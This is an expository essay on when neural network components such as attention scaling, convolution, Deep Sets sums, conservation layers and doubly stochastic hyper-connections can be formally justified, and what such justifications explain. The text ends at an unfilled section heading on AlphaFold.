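# Formal justification of neural network components and its bearing on explanation

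## What a model component is and what it means to justify one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Before that, people decide how many stages the function has, what each stage computes and how the stages connect. Each decision adds a component to the network, and justifying a component means giving a reason for including it. Sometimes the reason is a proof that the component follows from a property the function must have. More often, it is that networks with the component scored better than networks without it.

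Several of the best-known components scored well before theorists could justify them, and the theory is still incomplete. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, refers to "empirically designed deep networks" and to recent efforts to build a theory of what they already contain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares the field with flight, where trial and error produced aeroplanes, which helped to motivate aerodynamics, which then led to better aeroplanes. On that view, a mature theory could one day guide network design too. Whether either kind of reason helps anyone understand a trained network is a separate question, and people disagree about it.

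### The parts of a network

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, a vector $x$, and puts out another. The plainest sort computes

$$h = \phi(Wx + b),$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ hold the adjustable values, or weights. One entry of $h$, together with the row of weights behind it, is a neuron. The function $\phi$ is the activation function, which the layer applies to each number separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

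The network needs some activation function that is not a straight line. If we leave out $b$ for simplicity, two layers with no activation function compute $W_2(W_1x)$, which equals $(W_2W_1)x$, so they can do nothing that a single matrix cannot. The same is true of a hundred layers. This proves that such a function is needed, but it gives no reason to prefer ReLU.

The weights start out random. To train the network, the designer picks a loss, a number $L(\theta)$ that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones when the weights have the values $\theta$. The computer then repeats the step

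$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

many thousands of times. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, so every step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This procedure is gradient descent. In its usual, stochastic form each step uses only a small batch of examples.

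Large networks usually also contain skip connections and normalisation steps. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the result is $x + F(x)$ instead of $F(x)$. A normalisation step rescales the numbers that pass through it. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) put both around every layer of the transformer, the design that today's language models build on.

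The transformer's distinctive part is attention. An attention layer works on a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and lets the output at each position depend on all the others. For every position it computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the position's own vector with three learned matrices. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key (multiply entry by entry and add up) gives a score for that pair. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

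$$\text{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

These are attention weights, which the layer computes afresh for every input, unlike the weights that training sets. The layer's output is the average of the values under them. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ entries in each key, the whole operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

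Suppose a sequence has two positions, and one query has scores of 2 and 0 after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The exponentials are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, which sum to 8.39, so the attention weights are $7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$ and $1/8.39 \approx 0.12$. The output is 0.88 times the first value plus 0.12 times the second. Scores of 5 and 3 would give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the difference between the scores.

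A transformer layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original base model had eight heads per layer, each with $d_k = 64$. The formula does not depend on the order of the positions, so the designers also added a vector for each position, called a position encoding, to the inputs.

### Designed components and learned parts

Everything in that inventory except the values of the weights is a component, meaning a part that the designer chooses before training. Training then produces learned parts, which are structures inside the network with an identifiable role, such as a set of weights, a neuron or an attention head. For example, the attention formula is a component, while a trained head that identifies the subject of a verb would be a learned part.

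*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. It states that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The reason, according to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), is that the network's algorithm develops during training, so nobody can know from the design which algorithm it is.

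The heads and neurons that a designer builds into a network do not always do one job each after training. Vaswani and colleagues found that different heads in their trained models did different tasks, and that many appeared sensitive to syntax. But according to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers have since found single neurons and heads that respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats the poor fit between such units and functional roles as a core open problem.

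In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into a sum of very simple matrices, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. One attention head looked like a familiar type, the previous-token head, because it put around 60% of its attention on the preceding token (a word or piece of a word). This behavior depended largely on one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix. The model needed the query piece on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%, and both had substantial weight in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it.

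In this example, the learned part spans more than one designed unit. The example is limited evidence because it comes from one small model and the parts depend on the decomposition method. Still, it shows that we can't assume a justified component comes with a learned part of the same shape.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Someone who asks "Why is there attention in this model?" may want to know why the designer included it, or what it does in this trained model across the inputs the model receives. Or they may want to know why the model gave a particular output, and suspect that attention had something to do with it.

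Sharkey and colleagues treat the last two as separate questions that drive different lines of research: how a model solves a general class of problems, and why it made a particular decision. People usually answer the second with a post hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's outputs that a separate method produces. A typical example is a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most for an image label. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that such explanations may be useful without showing how the model works.

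The question about the designer's reasons differs from the other two because its answer can be the same for models that do different things. The reason for dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is the same in a model that translates German as in one that writes computer code, so it cannot by itself explain any difference between them. Someone whose loan application was rejected by a bank's model learns nothing about her case from the fact that softmax outputs sum to one. She might still benefit indirectly if a well-justified design made the other two questions easier to answer, or if it let an engineer trace a failure to a specific component, which some philosophers call component-level understanding.

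### Transparency of the model, the design and the algorithm

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) call a method transparent if its designer can describe and motivate the processes that fit its parameters and generate its outputs. They distinguish three forms of transparency. A method has model transparency if one can write down its structure mathematically. It has design transparency if the designer chose its components for specific reasons, usually based on knowledge of the application. It has algorithmic transparency if one can trace how training arrives at the solution.

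Two examples show these coming apart. A kernel method makes predictions by adding up kernel functions, each of which measures how similar a new data point is to some known one. Anyone can write down the sum. In the standard cases training solves a convex problem, one whose loss surface is a single bowl, and reaches a unique solution. The model and the algorithm are therefore transparent, but the choice of kernel may not be. A designer may reach for the common Gaussian kernel,

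$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

in which similarity falls off with ordinary straight-line distance, and be unable to say why that distance suits the data. If she replaces it with a distance that means something in her field, the design becomes more transparent.

A neural network also has model transparency by this definition, because one can write out its formulas. A layer that the designer chose from domain knowledge has design transparency. But the same designer often chooses the number of parameters, the layer size and the nonlinearity in a way that Roscher and colleagues call ad hoc or heuristic, and those choices lack design transparency. The training algorithm is easy to state, but its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) also tend to be chosen heuristically, and the particular solution is hard to reproduce because the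 loss has several local minima.

Roscher and colleagues do not accept good performance as the right kind of reason for a design choice. Their survey includes a system by Stewart and Ermon that tracks objects, such as a thrown ball, in video. Its loss function encodes the laws of motion, and Roscher and colleagues count that part of the design as transparent. The rest is a standard convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, with a standard optimiser. They find no design transparency there, because people usually choose these standard parts because they work well.

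The justifications they do accept are fairly undemanding, however. The survey's partly transparent designs include a network for classifying signs of exoplanets, whose builders fed in the properties of the star on the assumption that these correlate with the answer. That assumption may be correct, but the definition requires only that a designer have a reason, not that the reason be right. Tuia, Roscher and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Collective Agenda on AI for Earth Science Data Analysis*, require even less. They say that a transparent model gives access to its components and "ideally" a motive for choosing them. They also class traditional networks as black boxes, on the ground that the formulas, though available, are too complex for users.

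Roscher and colleagues describe their view as closely related to Lipton's, but the two sets of terms correspond less closely than this suggests. Lipton's simulatability applies to a whole model and requires that a person could work through every calculation in reasonable time, given the input and parameters. Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree represents all patients with blood pressure above a certain value. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training algorithm, for example through a proof that it converges to a unique solution. Such proofs exist for linear models, but Lipton held that they do not exist for deep learning.

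A large transformer has model transparency because its formulas fit on a page, but it has no simulatability. Design transparency concerns choices made before training, whereas decomposability also covers what each trained parameter means. A designer could derive every layer from first principles and still not know what a given weight represents. Only the two notions of algorithmic transparency roughly agree.

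Later papers use Lipton's terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) ranks them, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton applied algorithmic transparency to the procedure that trains a model, but Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, apply it to the procedure by which the model generates its output. They also mark all three properties "not applicable" for multilayer networks. Design transparency must be judged separately for each component, because some components of a network have it and others do not.

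### Five tests for a formal justification

A formal justification is a proof or derivation of the component from a stated requirement and stated assumptions. This is a stricter standard than design transparency because the reason for the component must also be valid. There is some practical demand for reasons of this general kind. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, requires documentation that links the choice of model components to reliability requirements and explains why the architecture suits the application.

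Equations alone do not justify a component. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticize "mathiness", mathematics that impresses without clarifying, and theorems that do not support a paper's main claims. Their best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. It includes a convergence theorem for convex problems, although the paper is mainly about non-convex ones, and other researchers later showed that the proof was incorrect.

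The following five tests are working criteria for judging the derivations in the later sections. They are not an established standard.

1. The requirement is one that the task really has.
2. The derivation is valid, and its assumptions hold where people use the component.
3. The component as built is the component that the derivation describes.
4. The requirement favours this component over the alternatives.
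5. The justification has a consequence that someone can measure in a trained network.

The factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ in the attention formula is a good test case because Vaswani and colleagues gave a short derivation for it. They assume that the entries of a query $q$ and a key $k$ are independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product $q_ik_i$ also has mean 0 and variance 1. The score $q \cdot k$ is a sum of $d_k$ such products, so it has variance $d_k$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{d_k}$. With $d_k = 64$, raw scores typically lie about 8 away from zero, and dividing by 8 brings their variance back to 1.

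The requirement behind the division by 8 is that training should work. With two scores, the first attention weight $p$ changes with its score at the rate $p(1-p)$. For scores of 2 and 0, that rate is about 0.1. Without the division, the scores would be 16 and 0 and the rate about one ten-millionth, so gradient descent would barely adjust the scores. Vaswani and colleagues wrote only that they "suspect" this mechanism, but they cited evidence that unscaled dot-product attention performs worse than additive attention, a rival scoring method, when $d_k$ is large. The requirement therefore seems real, though not firmly established.

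Softmax is more open to this objection. A derivation of softmax might start from the requirement that attention weights sum to one, so that positions compete for a fixed total. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) notes that in some applications, such as answering questions about images, it makes sense for positions not to compete. It includes experiments with a sigmoid function, which gives each score its own weight between 0 and 1. For those applications, the derivation of softmax could be flawless and still rest on the wrong requirement.

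The arithmetic behind $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ is correct, and its assumptions are reasonable at the start of training, when the weights are random. But designers use the factor throughout training, and the assumptions become less reasonable as training goes on, because a useful head's queries match some keys better than others. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) reports that the correlation between queries and keys grows over repeated steps of gradient descent. In the extreme case where a query and a key coincide, the raw score is around $d_k$, which is 64 in the example, and the factor reduces it only to 8.

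The component as built almost certainly matches the derivation here, since the factor is a single number. The match is less certain when a proof covers an idealised layer and the working code only approximates it.

Dividing by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$ would also stop the scores from growing with the size of the keys. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* compares the two scalings for very large keys and finds that training changes the attention scores appreciably under both. At initialisation, however, $1/d_k$ makes all scores zero and all heads identical, while $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ gives random scores. The square root therefore follows from requiring that scores have variance 1 at initialisation, but not from the weaker requirement that they not blow up, so someone has to argue for the stronger one.

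The derivation implies that the variance of the scores at initialisation should stay near 1 whatever $d_k$ is, which can be measured. It does not cover long training runs, where a fixed factor seems not to be enough. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), which discusses another fixed factor, points out that static scaling helps to control the size of scores across models of different widths but does not limit how much they change from step to step, and that these changes can destabilise training at high learning rates. It proposes adjusting the learning rate of the query weights according to the size of the key weights, and vice versa.

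A derivation can also be sound while the benefit it promises fails to appear. Vaswani and colleagues built their position encoding from sines and cosines, so that the encoding of position $p + k$ is a linear function of the encoding of position $p$, with coefficients that depend only on the offset $k$. This follows from a school identity:

$$\sin\omega(p+k) = \cos(\omega k)\sin(\omega p) + \sin(\omega k)\cos(\omega p).$$

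"Attention Is All You Need" hypothesised that the property would make it easy for the model to attend by relative position. The paper also tested encodings learned from data, which have no such guarantee, and got nearly identical results. It kept the sinusoids for a different reason: they might extend to sequences longer than any in training.

The other kind of support is empirical justification, which is evidence that models with a component do better on some measure than models without it. This evidence usually comes from ablation, which means removing or replacing one component and measuring what changes. It supports a claim about the particular data, model size and amount of tuning tested. Because it doesn't depend on any assumption about why the component helps, it can hold even if every proposed theory is wrong, but it also gives little guidance on what will happen when the conditions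 change.

It can also go wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt describe papers that introduce many changes at once without ablations, so nobody can tell which change produced the gain. They also cite Melis and colleagues, who traced a series of published improvements in language modelling to better hyperparameter tuning rather than the new architectures the original papers had credited. When the models were compared on equal terms, the best was the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997. Even a clean ablation doesn't show why a change helped. Batch normalisation, which rescales a neuron's values across a batch of examples, came with an explanation that other papers repeated as fact, but Lipton and Steinhardt point to evidence that the explanation may be wrong.

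## Components derived from a requirement by proof

For a few components, the justification is a theorem that holds for every setting of the weights. The argument for $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ assumes random weights, so it becomes less reliable as training proceeds. Such a theorem holds throughout training, because gradient descent changes only the weights.

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns convolution. Its requirement is equivariance, which means that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. If the contents of a photograph move ten pixels to the right, a map of the edges in the photograph should move with them.

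### Convolution follows from shift equivariance

The smallest interesting case has three numbers arranged in a circle, $x = (x_0, x_1, x_2)$, so that position 0 comes after position 2. A shift $S$ moves each number on by one place, which gives $Sx = (x_2, x_0, x_1)$. A linear layer multiplies $x$ by a $3 \times 3$ matrix $W$ with nine free weights. The requirement is that shifting first and applying $W$ second gives the same result as doing them in the other order:

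$$WSx = SWx \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from input position $j$ to output position $i$, with positions counted around the circle, so that $2 + 1 = 0$. The shifted signal has $x_{j-1}$ at position $j$. Entry $i$ of the left side is therefore

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_{j-1} = \sum_j w_{i,j+1}\,x_j,$$

and entry $i$ of the right side is $\sum_j w_{i-1,j}\,x_j$. These can agree for every $x$ only if the coefficients agree, so $w_{i,j+1} = w_{i-1,j}$. Moving $i$ on by one gives

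$$w_{i+1,j+1} = w_{ij}.$$

A step down and to the right in the matrix never changes the weight. The nine weights therefore fall into three groups of three, and each weight depends only on the difference $i - j$. If $c_{i-j}$ stands for the shared value, the matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} c_0 & c_2 & c_1 \\ c_1 & c_0 & c_2 \\ c_2 & c_1 & c_0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j c_{i-j}\,x_j.$$

The formula for $y_i$ defines the circular convolution of $x$ with the filter $c$. The converse also holds, so every matrix of this form commutes with shifts. With $c = (2, 1, 0)$, for example, the input $(5, 0, 0)$ gives $(10, 5, 0)$, and the shifted input $(0, 5, 0)$ gives $(0, 10, 5)$.

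The layer's ReLU applies the same function at every position, so it commutes with shifts, as does adding a bias that is the same at every position. A chain of equivariant layers is also equivariant, since each layer passes the shift on to the next.

For a signal of length $n$, the requirement reduces the number of weights in a linear layer from $n^2$ to $n$. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 positions, so an unrestricted linear layer would need 100 million weights and an equivariant one 10,000. Actual convolutional networks use small filters, such as 3 by 3, which have only nine weights. The proof doesn't require small filters. They come from a separate assumption, that nearby pixels matter most to one another, which needs its own justification.

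### The same result for other symmetries

Shifts are one example of a group, a collection of transformations in which any two can be combined and each can be undone. Rotations of a sphere form another group, and so do reorderings of a list. Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, proved a general version of the result for compact groups, which roughly means groups whose transformations cannot run off to infinity. A feedforward network is equivariant to such a group if and only if the linear part of every layer is a generalised convolution. For a finite or countable group, the operation is

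$$(f * \chi)(u) = \sum_v f(uv^{-1})\,\chi(v),$$

where $f$ holds the layer's inputs, $\chi$ is the filter, and $u$ and $v$ are transformations. For shifts, $uv^{-1}$ is simply $u - v$, and the formula becomes ordinary convolution.

The "if" half takes a few lines to prove, as it does for three numbers, and the "only if" half needs more mathematics. The "only if" half also relies on Kondor and Trivedi's definition of an equivariant network, which requires the activations in *every* layer to transform in the prescribed way. A network can be equivariant from input to output without meeting that condition. For example, two linear layers with matrices $A$ and $A^{-1}$ and no activation function between them return the input unchanged, which commutes with shifts, yet $A$ need not be a convolution. Designers can therefore use the theorem to build the symmetry into each layer, but it doesn't show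 that every network with a shift-equivariant output must consist of convolutions.

*A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (Cohen, Geiger and Weiler, 2018) proves a related theorem for linear layers and a wider class of groups, which includes shifts of an unbounded plane. The layers can also handle fields, which attach a number or a vector to each point. Rotating a wind map, for example, means moving every arrow to its new place and also turning the arrow itself, so an equivariant layer has to keep track of both.

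The central step in their proof is the one from the circle of three. A general linear layer has a weight $\kappa(g, g')$ for each pair of an output location $g$ and an input location $g'$. Equivariance requires

$$\kappa(ug, ug') = \kappa(g, g')$$

for every transformation $u$, so the weight can depend only on how $g'$ lies relative to $g$. A function of two locations becomes a function of one, which is the filter. Cohen and colleagues say frankly that a professional mathematician in the area would not find the mathematics surprising. What they add is a way to check whether a proposed equivariant layer is the most general one possible.

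Designers do not always use everything a requirement permits. In a graph network, which works on items joined by links, each item usually adds up its neighbours' labels and updates its own label from the total. The result must not depend on how the items are numbered. Kondor and Trivedi show that this requirement severely restricts the layer but still permits more than the usual sum.

Their treatment of the sphere led to practical designs such as spherical Fourier neural operators, which are designed for global weather forecasting. Convolution becomes multiplication when a signal is written as a combination of waves. On the sphere, these waves are the spherical harmonics, so the operators apply their filters by multiplying the coefficients of the harmonics by learned numbers. However, a computer must store the weather on a grid, and no grid on a sphere has all the sphere's symmetries, so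 the working code only approximates the theorem's exact result for the continuous sphere.

### Edges and downsampling break the guarantee

Ordinary image networks also depart from Kondor and Trivedi's theorem. The three-number signal had no edges because it lay on a circle. Kondor and Trivedi instead avoid edges by treating an image as part of an infinite grid with zeros outside the picture. A working network usually pads the picture with zeros too, but then discards whatever a layer computes outside the frame.

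That makes a difference by the second layer. For example, with four positions in a row and a filter that averages each value with its two neighbours, the input $(0, 9, 0, 0)$ gives $(3, 3, 3, 0)$ after one layer and $(2, 3, 2, 1)$ after two. Moving the 9 one place left gives the input $(9, 0, 0, 0)$, which becomes $(3, 3, 0, 0)$ and then $(2, 2, 1, 0)$. This last result begins with 2 instead of the 3 that a true shift would produce. The value is too low because the second layer lacks the 3 that the first layer should have produced just outside the frame. Near an edge, the output therefore depends on position as well as content, and in a deep network the affected zone grows with every layer.

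Downsampling causes a different failure. Many networks keep only every second position at certain layers to save computation. If a layer keeps positions 0 and 2 of the signal $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, the output is $(1, 0)$. Shifting the signal by one gives $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, from which the layer keeps $(0, 0)$, losing the 1. Shifting the signal by two gives the output $(0, 1)$, which is the original output shifted by one. The layer is therefore equivariant only to even shifts. After five such stages, the guarantee covers only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

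Both failures occur because the component as built differs from the one the proof describes, not because the proof is wrong. This is why the five tests in the previous section included comparing the two. How much the difference matters depends on the task. An object in the middle of a large picture may never come near the affected zone, but a small object that moves by one pixel can cross a downsampling boundary anywhere in the picture.

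### Adding up the elements of a set

Some inputs have no order at all, such as the points that a laser scanner measures on the surface of an object. A function of such a set should be permutation-invariant, meaning that its output stays the same when someone lists the elements in a different order. The Deep Sets design does this by applying one function $\phi$ to each element, adding up the results and applying a second function $\rho$ to the total:

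$$f(X) = \rho\left(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\right).$$

The network learns $\phi$ and $\rho$. Since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, the output doesn't either, whatever the weights are. The harder question is whether the design excludes any useful permutation-invariant functions, since some might not be expressible as a function of a sum.

Zaheer and colleagues answered this in 2017 with two theorems, which Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues set out in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019). The first covers sets whose possible elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $\phi$ turn element number $k$ into $4^{-k}$. The set that contains elements 1 and 3 then has the total $4^{-1} + 4^{-3} = 0.265625$, which is 0.101 in base 4. The digits of this single number show exactly which elements are present, so $\rho$ can return the right answer for any function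 of the set.

The second theorem covers continuous functions of $M$ numbers between 0 and 1. Here $\phi$ turns each $x$ into the list $(1, x, x^2, \ldots, x^M)$, and the sums of these powers determine the original numbers. Suppose that two unknown numbers have a sum of 0.8 and that their squares have a sum of 0.4. Their product must be $(0.8^2 - 0.4)/2 = 0.12$, so they are the solutions of

$$t^2 - 0.8t + 0.12 = 0,$$

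which are 0.2 and 0.6. Nothing has been lost except the order, and $\rho$ can now compute the maximum, the median or any other continuous function of the two.

Wagstaff and colleagues object to how people had read the first theorem. The base-4 code works in theory, but it gives unrelated codes to numbers that are very close together. They prove that, for some functions of sets of fractions, any $\phi$ that maps each element to a single number must be discontinuous at every point. The universal approximation theorem covers continuous functions, so one could not expect a network to learn such a $\phi$. The second theorem is more relevant in practice, but it requires more sums for larger sets.

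Wagstaff and colleagues also prove that this growth is unavoidable. If the sum has $N$ entries and the set has $M$ elements, with $N < M$, some continuous permutation-invariant functions cannot be represented, including the maximum. If $\rho$ could always compute the maximum from the total, one could subtract the contribution of the largest element, compute the next largest from what remains, and continue until one had the whole set. The total would therefore have to be different for every set. But no continuous function can map $M$ independent numbers to fewer than $M$ without giving two different inputs the same output. They also show that $N = M$ is enough, even for sets of varying size up to $M$.

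This result concerns exact answers on every possible set, which is often more than a task requires. The mean, for instance, needs only a sum and a count. Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to find the median of sets of different sizes, averaging each result over 500 runs. The error fell as $N$ grew, then levelled off before $N$ reached $M$. The value of $N$ at which this happened rose roughly in line with the size of the set, as the theorem would suggest. Their explanation for the lower value is that the networks had learned to estimate the median for the kinds of data they had seen, which takes less information than computing it exactly. I don't think the experiment contradicts the theorem, because the networks were solving this easier problem.

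The theorem shows that a sum suffices, but not that it is the only option or the easiest to train. Taking the largest value in each entry also gives a result that doesn't depend on order. Wagstaff and colleagues note that an attention layer without position encodings can in principle match the sum, because it could learn to weight every element equally. Practical versions of Deep Sets are also more elaborate than the formula. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) describes how they first pass the elements through several layers that treat every element alike, and add up only at the end.

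### A layer that conserves energy

In physics, the requirement is often a conservation law rather than a symmetry. The simplest way to build in such a law is to let the network predict all but one of the quantities and compute the last by subtraction.

Suppose that 10 units of energy enter a system and leave it by three routes, so that $y_1 + y_2 + y_3 = 10$. An ordinary network might predict 4, 3 and 2, and one unit would disappear. In the constrained version, the network predicts only $y_1 = 4$ and $y_2 = 3$, and a fixed final layer computes

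$$y_3 = 10 - y_1 - y_2 = 3.$$

The total is 10 for every setting of the weights, but the individual predictions can still be wrong. If the true values are 5, 3 and 2, the network has assigned one unit to the wrong output, even though its total is correct. If the total was mismeasured and is really 11, the layer guarantees that at least one output is wrong.

*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) uses this method in a network that imitates the effects of clouds and convection in a climate model. The network takes in the state of a column of air and predicts more than 200 quantities, mostly rates of heating and moistening at 30 heights. These must obey four conservation laws, for energy, water and two kinds of radiation. Small violations matter because a climate simulation runs for decades, and the spurious energy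 can exceed the effect of the greenhouse gases that the simulation is meant to study.

They trained on 42 million samples and compared the constrained network with an unconstrained one, a network whose loss function penalises violations, and a linear regression. In the test results below, violations are measured as the average squared amount by which the predictions break the four laws.

| Method | Mean squared error (W² m⁻⁴) | Violation (W² m⁻⁴) |
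|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | about 290 | 28 |
| Unconstrained network | about 150 | 90 |
| Network with a penalty (1% of the loss) | about 150 | 38 |
| Network with conservation layers | about 150 | 0.00000000085 |

The unconstrained network was much more accurate than the linear regression but violated the conservation laws more. The penalty reduced the violations but left large ones on many samples. The conservation layers reduced them to the level of rounding error. The network's prediction error was 149 without these layers and 152 with them, an increase of about 2%.

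The three-route example suggests that some of the lost accuracy comes from computing an output by subtraction. If the errors in $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the error in $y_3$ is minus their sum and has variance $2\sigma^2$. Beucler and colleagues found larger errors in the outputs that their layers computed by subtraction. They then trained five networks, each with the subtraction at a different height. The overall errors were similar, but each network did worse at the height where it used subtraction. Because the error moved with the subtraction, this is unusually good evidence that the subtraction caused it. Giving the subtracted outputs more weight in the loss removed their extra error but raised the overall error.

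The requirement can also be met by doing the subtraction after training. Beucler and colleagues also trained networks on the other outputs alone and did the subtraction afterwards. These networks obeyed the laws equally well, and their total error was within 3% of the constrained networks'. The main advantage of including the subtraction during training is that errors in the subtracted outputs are used to adjust the network, which usually made those outputs more accurate.

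Obeying the laws made the network better at predicting the combined heating term in the energy law, but not the separate parts of that term. A network can conserve energy exactly and still put the heat at the wrong altitude. Beucler and colleagues warn that the network may also fail in the tropics of a warmer climate.

### Mixing matrices that cannot amplify

A more recent theorem of this type concerns the skip connections in large language models. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the original signal is still present after many layers as one term in a sum. This is part of the usual explanation for why such deep networks can be trained.

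Hyper-connections replace the single signal with several parallel streams, typically four. Each layer reads a combination of the streams, writes its output back to them and mixes them with a learned matrix $H$. If $x_l$ holds the streams before layer $l$, the mixing contributes $H_l x_l$ to the streams after it. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, reports that hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027 in a preliminary test and that the mixing matrix alone accounted for 0.022 of this.

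A signal that passes through 80 layers is multiplied by 80 mixing matrices, and if each enlarges it by only 10%, the total enlargement is $1.1^{80}$, or about 2,000. Xie and colleagues measured the largest possible amplification of the signal through the layers of a model with 27 billion parameters. It reached peaks of about 3,000, compared with 1 for an ordinary skip connection. The loss of the same kind of model jumped unexpectedly at around 12,000 training steps, when the gradients also became unstable.

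Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic. Its entries must be zero or positive, and every row and every column must sum to 1. With two streams, all such matrices have the form

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} a & 1-a \\ 1-a & a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

With $a = 0.7$, streams that hold 10 and 2 become

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 2 = 7.6 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 2 = 4.4.$$

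Each new value is a weighted average of the old ones, so neither can lie above 10 or below 2. The sum is still 12. A second layer with $a = 0.9$ gives 7.28 and 4.72, which again sum to 12. A single matrix with $a = 0.66$ would give the same result as both layers, because the product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic. The bound therefore holds for any number of layers.

The general proof is short. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so for each new value

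$$\left(\sum_j h_{ij}x_j\right)^2 \le \sum_j h_{ij}x_j^2.$$

Summing over all rows $i$ turns the right side into $\sum_j x_j^2$, the squared length of the original signal, because every column sums to 1. Mixing can therefore never make the signal longer. The same bound applies to the gradients, because they travel backwards through the transposed matrices, which are also doubly stochastic. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) lists the same three properties: no amplification, closure under multiplication and a preserved average.

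Xie and colleagues report that models with the constraint trained stably at large scale and kept the performance advantage of hyper-connections, although training took 6.7% longer with four streams. According to *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026), DeepSeek has since used the design in its V4 model. The predicted fault, its measurement in a large model and the proof of the remedy fit together perhaps better than for any other recent component. However, most of the evidence comes from the company that designed the component. Xie and colleagues also link the jump in the loss to the unstable gradients but report the amplification separately, so they do not show that the amplification caused the jump.

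The guarantee applies only to the mixing. Every layer also adds its own output to the streams, and the theorem puts no limit on those additions, so it doesn't guarantee that the signals as a whole stay bounded. It also doesn't prevent the streams from becoming alike. In the example, the difference between the two streams fell from 8 to 3.2 in one step, because a matrix with $a = 0.7$ multiplies it by 0.4. Twenty such steps would leave almost nothing of the original difference. The mixing would preserve their average, but any new difference between the streams would have to come from the later layers.

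The code also only approximates the matrix in the proof. As *cmHC* (2026) explains, the standard method starts with a matrix of positive numbers and repeatedly divides its rows and columns by their sums. Starting from rows $(4, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$, dividing the rows and then the columns once gives columns that sum to 1 and rows that sum to about 0.92 and 1.08. More rounds, usually 20 in total, bring the row sums closer to 1, but a gap may remain for very uneven matrices. A gap of 1% in the same direction in each of 80 layers would put the total off by a factor of 2.2, which is far better than 3,000 but does not meet the theorem's bound. A designer can close the gap by building the matrix as a weighted average of reorderings. With two streams, this is $a$ times the matrix that leaves them in place plus $1 - a$ times the matrix that swaps them, which is exactly doubly stochastic for any $a$ between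 0 and 1.

Stability alone does not require doubly stochastic matrices. Xie and colleagues want the signal to keep its average and not grow, and they want the streams to exchange information, which rules out the ordinary skip connection. With four streams, the matrix with $-\tfrac12$ on the diagonal and $\tfrac12$ everywhere else meets all these conditions. It turns $(10, 2, 4, 8)$ into $(2, 10, 8, 4)$, which has the same sum and the same length. Such matrices (rotations and reflections that preserve the average) can be multiplied together without amplifying anything, and they do not make the streams alike. They have negative entries, so the doubly stochastic choice follows only if one also insists on weighted averages, and there may be good practical reasons to do so.

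### AlphaFold and requirements that a component does not enforce

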